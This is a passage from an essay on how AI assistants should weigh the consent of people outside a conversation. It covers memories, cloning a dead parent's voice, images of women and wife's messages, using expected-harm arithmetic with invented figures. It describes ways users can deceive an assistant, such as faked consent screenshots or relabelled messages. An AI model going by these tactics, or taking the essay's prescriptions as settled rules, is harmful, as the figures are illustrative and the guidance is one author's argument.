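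The new Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. An assistant with a memory could easily repeat the friend's secret later in an unrelated chat, perhaps while somebody else was looking at the screen. It should not bring the secret up without a good reason. If the user wants to post the messages, the assistant could help him explain his side without names or quotations. If he appears nowhere in the thread and says he took it from his wife's phone, she did not give him the messages. The assistant could discuss what is worrying him without searching her conversations for evidence.

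Cloning a dead parent's voice is the hardest of the five, because nobody can ask the parent. A refusal also has more serious consequences than usual, since the user cannot come back later with the parent's permission. Hypothetical consent is relevant here. If a mother recorded stories for her grandchildren and spoke warmly of them hearing her voice after her death, a private recording of one more story might fit her commitments well. If she hated recordings, or would have found the idea disturbing because of her faith, that would be a good reason not to make one.

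But the assistant also has to consider living people, because a user who writes "my late father" could be trying to copy a living man's voice and telephone his bank. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ten out of 1,000 such requests came from fraudsters, and that each fraud did 200 times as much harm as disappointing a grieving son or daughter. Allowing every request would do 2,000 units of harm, while refusing them all would do 990. A claim that is nearly always true may therefore not be enough to justify allowing the request.

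A general assistant should therefore not create a reusable clone on the user's word. It can clean up old recordings, transcribe them or arrange them for a funeral, since these tasks use what the parent said. A specialised service could reasonably go further if it confirmed the death and the family relationship, checked for any objection the parent had left, and supplied a clearly labelled, fixed recording. These steps would remove most of the opportunity for fraud, but they would not establish that the parent consented, and relatives may still disagree about what she would have wanted.

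### What the assistant should say

If a user asks whether a picture of a woman looks consensual, the assistant should say something like, "I can't tell that from the photograph. It doesn't show what she agreed to or whether she has changed her mind." The assistant should not reply that she seems happy with it, because the user could treat that answer as proof of consent, show it to a platform or use it to reassure himself. If the picture or conversation contains a clear refusal, the assistant can say so, since it is then reporting what someone said.

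The assistant should be equally careful about accusing the user. A picture of a woman looking away from the camera is not enough evidence to tell him that he photographed her secretly. When the user asks for an image of the acquaintance, the assistant could say, "I don't make nude or sexual images of real people." This rule applies to every user, so stating it does not imply that this one is lying. The assistant can be more direct when the user has supplied the evidence himself. If he writes that the woman shown would be horrified to see the post, it can answer, "You've said she would object, so I won't help publish it."

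The assistant's explanation for a refusal also has to be accurate. "I can't verify her consent" suggests that proof would change the answer, so the assistant should say it only when that is true. Otherwise, the user may find or fake a screenshot showing consent and then be refused again.

For the same reason, the assistant should rarely ask "Do you have her permission?", because a dishonest user will learn which answer to give. Questions about the task are usually more useful. Asking "Is this just for you, or are you planning to share it?" may reveal a narrower action, and it may prompt an honest user who had not thought about the other person to ask for her permission.

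OpenAI's published changes support this approach. Its release notes describe a move in 2025 to a refusal style called safe completion, intended to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. An assistant ought to be clear that it can't tell from content alone whether a depicted person consented, but it does not have to mention this every time someone crops a photograph, because people soon stop reading a warning that appears on everything.

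### Paternalism and trust

One objection is that such an assistant would be paternalistic. Most of its users are adults, and many do not want software to supervise how they treat their friends. OpenAI shares some of this concern. Its 2025 Model Spec lets context override as many of the default rules as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. Refusing to digitally undress a user's acquaintance in a picture is not paternalistic, because it protects her rather than the user. The charge of paternalism is stronger when the assistant refuses to help a woman with an intimate picture of herself, or assumes that she must be a victim because she posed for one, since it then overrides the person whose consent matters most. A general assistant that cannot confirm who she is may still have to refuse to make such a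 picture, but it should admit that the rule can be wrong in her case. It should also discuss such pictures, help her adjust privacy settings and answer questions about sharing them safely, none of which requires proof of identity.

A subtler risk is paternalism towards people outside the conversation. An assistant that often predicts what others would want may start to protect them from things they do not mind, such as a friendly caricature at a retirement party. Ordinary norms therefore matter in the procedure, and a guess about someone's feelings should count for less than what she has said.

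The opposite objection is that the procedure trusts users too much. A jealous husband can paste his wife's messages and describe them as a conversation with a friend, or edit the thread so that it seems addressed to him, and the assistant will summarise it. This will sometimes happen, and better inference from the text would not prevent it, because he controls the text.

An assistant should therefore trust a claim less when a liar would gain more from it. The husband has already read the messages, so a summary adds less harm than the snooping did. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 people who want a summary are reading someone else's messages without permission, and that helping one of them is five times as bad as refusing an honest user. If refusing one honest user counts as one unit of harm, helping everyone would cause 250 units and refusing everyone would cause 950. Someone who falsely claims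 to be a victim also gains little beyond advice, but someone who falsely claims that a voice belongs to their dead father could get a working copy of a living man's voice.

The figures may be wrong for a particular service. An assistant built into an app for monitoring spouses would have many more dishonest users, so its developer should not copy a general assistant's default. An assistant should also stop trusting someone who has contradicted himself. If he asks for a summary of "my friend's messages" and then asks how to keep his wife from noticing that he has her phone, the assistant has learned something it could not have learned from the messages alone, and it should stop helping.
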